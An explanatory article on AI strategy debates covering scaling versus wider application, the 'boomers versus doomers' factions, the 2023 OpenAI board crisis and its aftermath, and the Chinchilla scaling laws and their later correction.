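# Scaling or applying AI: the strategy debate and the "boomers versus doomers" split

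## Two disputes about AI strategy and the terms they use

AI strategy covers the choices that governments and companies make about which artificial intelligence systems to build, how fast to build them and what to use them for. It involves two main disputes. The first is whether the next dollar or computer chip should go into a more capable AI model or into wider use of existing models. The second is whether companies should speed up work on the most capable models, or whether someone should restrain them because the results could be catastrophic. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, and all four combinations of answers have advocates, although people often treat the two as a single dispute between enthusiasts for bigger models and people who worry about the risks.

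### More capable models or wider use

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it to adjust these numbers. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests or do tasks. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

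A scaling-focused strategy puts most money and effort into building more capable general models. An application-focused strategy puts most of it into using existing models for particular purposes, in places such as hospitals or tax offices. People who favour application tend to think of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that many industries adopt and build on. They want diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy until it is in ordinary use.

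The two strategies compete because they need the same chips. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word) takes about 6ND FLOP, while processing one token in use takes about 2N. Total computation for use therefore exceeds that for training once customers have put roughly 3D tokens through the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and use matches that after 30 trillion tokens. The rule is crude (many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token), but it gives the right picture of the trade-off. A company with a fixed stock of chips can serve fewer customers while it trains a larger successor. The two strategies also compete for engineers and cash.

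Yet scaling and applying AI also support each other. Every application runs on a model that somebody paid to train, and revenue from customers helps pay for the next model. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expected AI revenue to grow fast alongside many trillions of dollars of spending on chips, data centers and power before 2030. A strategy focused on applications can also be expensive. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants legal caps on the computing power used for the largest models. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he expects that companies under such caps would still need huge amounts of specialized hardware, and would shift their resources to making smaller systems better and more specialized.

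The strategies also overlap in spending on inference. Models often give better answers to hard questions when they use more computation, so this spending can itself be a form of scaling. The size of a data center budget therefore doesn't show which strategy its owner has chosen.

### Faster or slower

In the dispute about pace, a "boomer" (the term doesn't refer to age) plays down catastrophic risk from AI and wants faster development. A "doomer" thinks unchecked AI could destroy humanity and wants to restrain it. The labels spread around the time of the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People called doomers often reject the word, and one practical reason to do so is its low status. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, describes it as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. The most extreme boomer position is effective accelerationism, the view that people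 should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* uses "accelerationists" as the general name for those who want no interference from government or from safety concerns they consider overblown.

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level. The term has no agreed definition, and some definitions have little to do with intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Superintelligence, a later stage, would far exceed human ability. Of the routes to it, doomers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable successors with little or no human help. Aschenbrenner thought that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If he is right,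 people would have very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. It is a much stronger measure than a requirement such as testing a model before release, which a company could meet without slowing down. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Americans who want faster development usually support it because it would replace many state rules with a single national one, which they hope will be permissive.

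### Four positions and how well they fit

The table's rows group people by where they want the next dollar spent, and its columns group them by what they want done about frontier development.

| | Speed it up | Restrain it or bind it with safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Aschenbrenner: trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race to superintelligence | Anthropic: builds frontier models and asks for regulation |
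| Wider use | White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan: winning means that the world uses American technology | Aguirre: controllable tools instead of AGI |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote his essays in June 2024, when by his account talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones. His introduction reads mostly as a forecast, but his recommendation comes through when he writes about China and says the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to AGI. That places him on the side of speed and scaling, but the "boomer" label fits him poorly because he calls control of systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem and says failure "could easily be catastrophic." This combination of views is common. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two stories about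 AI, one calling for a slowdown and global cooperation and the other for a unilateral sprint against China, and observes that many of the big players want to believe both.

The White House advisers defined victory by how widely the world uses American AI. "The metric is market share," Krishnan said in a September 2025 interview, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens that American systems process. A day earlier, he had said that American chips and models should be "the ones that the world uses," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser for AI, had made the same case in June. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* quotes him as saying that diffusion "is how technology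 companies win" and that an American share of 80 percent of global compute in five years would count as victory.

Sacks fits easily in the speed column. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that "Doomer narratives were wrong." He fits the application row less well. In the June speech he also wanted the United States to have the most computing power, with a large lead over China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he found it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place in a ranking of coding ability. Such rankings measure how good a model is, not how many people use it. The placement therefore matches how the two men defined winning, but only loosely matches what they wanted American companies to build.

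Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is relevant here because of both its spending and the statements of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that he gave a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity and had raised $7.3 billion to build it. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes him as saying on television in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves and would prefer "responsible and thoughtful regulation." His warnings and his fundraising are consistent if one accepts a premise that Vox attributes to him, that the danger is real unless AI companies and governments guide development carefully. On that premise, a careful company at the frontier is part of the remedy. "Safety-minded" describes these statements better than "restraining" does,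 because he asks for regulation but not for limits on the pace of development.

Aguirre would prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build what he calls Tool AI. He sorts systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. Systems with only one are the least troubling, such as an auction-bidding bot, a small language model or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he would forbid systems that fully combine all three. He would allow general systems up to human level, so his proposal permits more than narrow AI. He thinks people have barely begun to exploit existing models, and that biologists with good tools could get most of the medical benefits that AGI promises. He concedes that cures would come later, but argues that humanity can wait and still get the benefits, whereas it could not undo a catastrophe caused by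 rushing.

That argument's strength depends on the chance of getting every serious developer to wait, and Aguirre answers "maybe" when he asks whether society could manage even the tools. He again argued for purpose-built tools under human control in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 likewise contrasts controllable tools with a "race to replace" people.

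### Critics, populists and people who reject the labels

Some participants object to the questions themselves. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that boomers and doomers reinforce the same story. Companies attract investment by announcing that AGI is imminent, and that goal is then treated as more important than everything else, including the climate damage from data centers. People who warn of extinction describe the same all-powerful machine. In the institute's account, their warnings promote the companies' products, encourage an arms race with China and reduce the policy debate to a choice between faster and slower development, while governments neglect the effects that AI already has on people.

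As evidence that the story is wrong, the institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is now weak evidence about the limits of scaling. The institute's argument about who gains from AGI talk doesn't depend on the survey. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, September 2026) made a similar argument, citing the rocket company SpaceX, whose pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that AGI is near. The institute's claim that warnings of catastrophe mainly help the industry is weaker. Such warnings have sometimes helped it, but they are also the whole basis of Aguirre's proposal to stop the industry from building its main product.

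A related criticism concerns ideas more than money. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of futurist philosophies. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* explains that this bundle helps make sense of both the doomers and the accelerationists.

Populists start from concerns about who holds power. On the right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes "Skeptics" such as Senator Josh Hawley, who worry about lost jobs, the influence of Big Tech and harm to children. It contrasts them with techno-optimists such as Sacks and places most elected Republicans in a loosely pro-business middle. On the left, populists' main demand is a moratorium on new data centers. This demand doesn't fit neatly in the table because it would limit the computing capacity available both to train models and to run them.

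Alliances also form across party lines. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance. Chip exports divide people who otherwise agree. Sacks favours selling advanced American chips to China, while some AI-friendly conservative research institutes oppose it.

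Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, rejects the labels on different grounds. He writes that few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers." More importantly, he thinks most people who dismiss the doomers don't expect superintelligence at all. He calls them "normalizers," people who see AI as the technology industry's latest product and carry on the usual arguments about it. If he is right, the dispute about pace conceals a disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming. People who oppose restraint because they don't expect superintelligence have good reason to prefer application to scaling, while those who oppose it because they think superintelligence would be wonderful have very little.

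### Why two camps are too few

Attempts to count the camps have found more than two. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated people who fear distant catastrophes from people alarmed by present-day chatbots and deepfakes. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more systematic. Its author collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 prominent Twitter accounts, had an AI model summarise each account's views and grouped the summaries into five clusters: doomers, accelerationists, a "pragmatic safety establishment," advocates of open-source AI and sceptics of the current technical approach. The sample consists of people who post about AI a great deal, so the clusters reflect divisions among insiders and are weak evidence of how voters divide.

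Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute that she updated just after the 2026 midterm elections, counts six in American politics:

- The Tech Right expects abundance from AI, thinks regulation helps China and wants one federal law to preempt the states.
- AI Safety holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on frontier companies now.
- AI Ethics concentrates on bias and discrimination.
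- AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and want to make the industry's political money toxic.
- MAGA Populists, from Trump's own base, distrust Big Tech and have turned against data centers.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Only the first two resemble boomers and doomers, and even they aren't uniform. In an earlier edition, *AI Factions*, Gage notes that AI Safety includes both people who would shut down frontier development and supporters of Anthropic, whom the first group may regard as hypocrites. The factions also use the same words to mean different things, so a politician who promises "AI safety" commits to very little without specifying which kind. AI Safety uses "safety" to refer to extinction risk, AI Ethics uses it to refer to discrimination, and MAGA Populists use it to refer to the protection of children. The Tech Right considers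 it a disguised attempt by big companies to capture their regulators.

The same questions apply to each case from 2022 to December 2026. What did the company, government or electorate choose, and did spending match the speeches? What reasons did they give, and did those reasons depend on a forecast about AGI? Which faction pushed for the choice, and who else supported it for other reasons? What happened as a result that would not have happened anyway?

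## The 2023 crisis at OpenAI and the labels "boomer" and "doomer"

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and within five days he had his job back. The directors' explanations, and sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026, mostly support the view that the board dismissed Altman because the directors had stopped trusting what he told them. Many observers instead saw a fight between doomers who wanted to slow AI down and boomers who wanted to sell it.

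### A nonprofit board and a company that needed investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than a nonprofit could raise. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns and had a legal duty to uphold the mission, as Lawfare explains. The nonprofit's board, whose independent directors held no shares, controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested more than $10 billion for a 49% stake but got no seat on the board, according to The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*.

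People with no financial stake could therefore dismiss the chief executive, but the company depended on investors for money and computing power, and on employees who owned equity.

OpenAI's leaders had accepted this arrangement because they thought the mission required scaling. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, disputed that as a witness in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that commercial products needed huge computing power but that such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Her answer makes sense if safety research and policy work can fulfil the mission, but it is hard to accept if OpenAI has to build AGI itself.

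### From dismissal to return

Four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, by then chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University. The other two members, Altman himself and Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman, had no part in the decision.

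OpenAI's directors said in their announcement of 17 November 2023 that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its oversight, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned in protest. Microsoft had learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before he did.

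Investors and some employees spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, compared it to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985, according to Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. The board refused to reinstate Altman, and late on Sunday it replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

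On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and a group of OpenAI employees would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Goudarzi's *A tale of two camps* (2023) reports that more than 500 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. The number soon passed 700 out of 770, according to Helfrich's *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence against Altman, according to the news summary *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

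Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because Microsoft could pay the staff and supply the computers they needed. The directors could have kept legal control of the company, but it would have had almost no staff. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

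### How The Economist used the labels

The Economist published its article on 19 November, while the board was still holding out, and updated it the next day. The article treated the crisis as the most dramatic sign so far of a wider divide in Silicon Valley. It used both labels in the usual sense and described the doomers as wanting stricter regulation.

The Economist linked many doomers to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement has concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of money, and its donors fund AI safety research. Helfrich noted that some of OpenAI's directors had ties to the movement. The magazine's main example of a doomer was Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

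It linked boomers to effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), whose name plays on effective altruism. In *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, Lichtenberg (2023) reports that e/acc likely originated in the work of the British philosopher Nick Land. The movement holds that people should exploit innovation and capitalism to the fullest, even at the expense of social stability.

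Its most prominent supporter was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2023 he had published a 5,200-word "techno-optimist manifesto", which opens with "We are being lied to" and attacks the claims that technology takes jobs, lowers wages and increases inequality. His targets included far more than people who fear extinction. Helfrich quotes him as counting "social responsibility," "tech ethics" and "risk management" as part of a "mass demoralisation campaign" against technology. He also listed the precautionary principle among the techno-optimists' enemies.

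During the crisis, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread in which another executive told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot. An accelerationist account called "Beff Jezos" advised founders to keep effective altruists off their boards. David Sacks, then a venture capitalist, wanted founders and investors to replace the directors, and he wanted the nonprofit to become an ordinary corporation. They all blamed doomers or nonprofits before anyone outside the board knew its reasons.

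The Economist's categories were loose even at the time. It said the researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and the companies Hugging Face and Mistral appeared to sympathise with the boomers because they had argued for lighter regulation, a much milder position than effective accelerationism. It described Altman as sympathetic to both groups because he had called for guardrails while pushing for more powerful models and new products. Lichtenberg put Musk at the head of the doomers, although Musk was by then building a rival AI company. Helfrich belonged to neither group, since she thought AGI was nowhere near and wanted regulators to focus on present harms such as bias.

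### The commercial explanation

The Economist also offered a commercial explanation for the split, in which each group wanted the rules that would help its business. It observed that doomers tended to be well-funded early leaders with proprietary models, which outsiders can use only on the owner's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fitted this description. Boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open models.

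Reporting and testing requirements cost a start-up relatively more than a market leader, and rules that discourage open releases remove a cheap competitor. The leaders had reason to worry about open models. In a memo leaked in May 2023, Google insiders admitted that these models matched proprietary ones on some tasks at far lower cost, and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". That same month, 350 scientists and executives, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war, but none of the companies backing it paused work on more powerful models.

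The article names two companies that don't fit the pattern. Meta was one of the world's richest companies but gave away its Llama models. That contradicts the claim about wealthy companies, but it supports the broader idea that business interests shape views on openness. Meta earns its money from advertising, and it was betting that free tools would lead to more content to keep people on its apps. It was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, which does fit the pattern for a boomer.

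The commercial explanation is harder to apply to Apple. Its wealth should have made it a doomer and its lag in chatbots should have made it a boomer, but it said almost nothing on the subject. At its iPhone launch in September 2023, it presented many AI features without using the term "AI". Perhaps it stayed out of the debate because it sold phones and had no general model to sell or give away, in which case the commercial explanation applies only to companies that had one on the market.

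The explanation also fits the crisis at OpenAI poorly. OpenAI was the clearest example of an early leader with a proprietary model, and both sides of the dispute were inside it. The outside directors owned no shares and stood to gain nothing from protecting its lead. The founders had also adopted their mission seven years before ChatGPT gave them a lead to protect. Commercial interest probably better explains which rules companies asked for than why some of their people were afraid.

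Neither reading of the labels predicts who favoured scaling, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all training larger models in 2023, regardless of their positions on regulation.

### Did the board act to slow AI down?

Early press accounts described a clash over speed. Axios suggested that Sutskever may have convinced the outside directors that Altman was deploying AI too quickly. Goudarzi quoted The Atlantic's description of a power struggle between "two ideological extremes," one keen on rapid commercialization and the other afraid for humanity's survival. This was a reasonable guess, since Sutskever did worry about advanced AI and Altman had just announced a marketplace for customized versions of ChatGPT.

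Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

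The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, as OODAloop (2024) noted, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had reason to want the matter closed. But WilmerHale's finding about pace is more credible because it fits with what Toner says, and she disagrees with the new board about much else.

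Further evidence came from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. He confirmed the main points at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This timeline doesn't fit the idea that he acted out of sudden alarm about a new model.

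Other witnesses gave similar accounts. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him. Murati accused him of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her criticism carries particular weight because she had wanted him to stay, but her account and Sutskever's are not fully independent. He said in his deposition that most or all of his screenshots came from her and that he hadn't checked her reports with the other people involved. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying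 to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Safety mattered in the dispute mainly because the directors needed honest information about it. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, Futurism reported. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal," including building AGI safely. A board can't oversee a dangerous technology if it receives false reports, whether it wants development to go faster or slower.

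The best evidence for the popular account comes from the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever said in his deposition that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that the others supported it much more than he did. Practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. The discussions suggest that the outside directors trusted a safety-minded competitor, but Anthropic was also building frontier models, so a merger would not necessarily have slowed AI development.

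No court has decided who was right. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

### What changed at OpenAI

The new board had more business experience than the old one and less experience of AI safety. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In March 2024 Altman regained his seat, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who had all run or advised large organisations, joined as directors. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, both of which dealt with ordinary failures of corporate governance. Campbell testified that she had worried because the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience."

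OpenAI's safety staff shrank over the following year. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control systems smarter than people, left the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Hetzner, Leike had concluded that management wouldn't give his team the resources it had promised. He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Later in 2024 OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which had studied how to prepare for AGI, and she left because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted to do. More safety staff resigned in 2026.

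Few of those who left spoke out at first, but their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because until May 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was embarrassed by it.

Campbell also described a gradual shift from research to commercial products during her years at the company. Altman had listed research and safety ahead of products among his priorities in OpenAI's message to staff on his return, but her testimony and Leike's suggest that practice didn't match the message. The shift began before the crisis. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, and it had released ChatGPT and taken billions from Microsoft before the board acted. The crisis removed the directors most likely to object. OpenAI also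 kept scaling as it turned to products, and went on to plan some of the largest data centers in the world.

In 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still formally controls the business. The change partly met Sacks's demand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to undo the reorganization. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, argued that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. This is a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion valuation, and far more than any donor would have given the nonprofit.

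Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, considers the problem from the investors' side. It identifies OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as the only two firms ever to have fully insulated the guardians of their mission from investors, and calls the results "fiascos." Anthropic has a trust that appoints directors to protect its mission, but a large enough majority of shareholders can abolish it. The article predicts that this power will deter the trustees from attempting anything like what OpenAI's board did.

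## The American data center build-out and the case for scaling

Almost three years after the crisis at OpenAI, five American technology companies had committed to spending more than $3 trillion, much of it on data centers. Spending on this scale makes commercial sense if more computing power yields better models and customers will pay enough for the improvement. Some supporters of scaling also argue that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead.

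### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token in the text, developers calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. The loss is the average of these numbers, so lower is better.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

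L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
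- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their data.

Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to a model with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), and then to ten times the compute. Since compute is about 6ND, multiplying both N and D by √10 (about 3.16) multiplies compute by ten.

| | Training compute | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
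|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0564 | 0.1182 | 1.865 |

A loss of 1.937 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4%. With ten times the compute, this rises to about 15.5%. Most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove, so the gain is better judged by the removable part, which falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or by 29%. Returns also diminish, since the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 0.072 and a second would cut it by about 0.051.

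The regularity of these gains attracted companies more than their size did. A company can train small, cheap models, fit a curve to the results and estimate what an expensive model will achieve before paying for it. Because training compute is linked to ability, some laws, including California's, also use it to determine which models they cover.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. By that standard, most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. To check this, they trained the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. It was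 also much cheaper to run.

This result therefore helped people who wanted to apply models as well as those who wanted to scale them. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers have since trained small models on far more text than that because small models cost less to run.

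### The correction to the formula

The formula's constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in DeepMind's paper and found that the published curve fitted them badly. The curve also implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to get margins of error as narrow as those it published.

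One cause was that the fitting program stopped too early, because the original team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The other was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula as L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these values, the loss in the example is 1.974, and ten times the compute reduces it to 1.921. The recommendation to scale model size and training text equally still holds, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed both the error and the main finding from the same published figure. But the correction lowers Chinchilla's removable loss from 0.247 to 0.157, so the model had less room to improve than the first fit suggested.

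The formula is also less reliable for predicting much larger models, which is what an investor most wants from it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the completed DeepMind runs well, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted.

### What the formula leaves out

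Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how useful the model is. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection, including mathematical text, but it scored 32% on MMLU's college mathematics questions, compared with Gopher's 37%. It also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Gaps of a few points on such short tests may be chance, and Chinchilla won in 51 of the 57 subjects. Still, nobody could have predicted these scores from the loss. The formula is even less useful for predicting whether a model can finish a week's work for an accountant, or whether anyone would pay for it.

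It also assumes that developers can find enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the ideal training set is 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 292 trillion tokens for a model with ten trillion. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner put Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, at about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. Repeating text helps for a while, but the gains shrink to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner accepted that training on ever more web text would "run out" unless developers found something new.

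Developers have since found two other ways to spend compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the attempts and further training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. It works best where checking is easy, as in mathematics and programming, and it needs much less human writing. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that the gains follow an S-shaped curve:

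R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling (A and B have different meanings here than in the loss formula). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, about 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points, and the second adds less than 4.

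It is hard to tell from companies' data whether they are near such a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before the curve flattens, and that a formula with no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, fits the results equally well. Both formulas predicted results well for up to twice the compute in mathematics but less well in coding and planning, so companies can only guess what ten times the compute would bring.

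The other method is to use more computing power for inference, by letting a model reason at greater length or try a problem several times. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A company spreads the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody asks a hard question.

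### From trend lines to a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner turned the technical case for scaling into a strategic one. His argument has three steps, and each needs the one before it.

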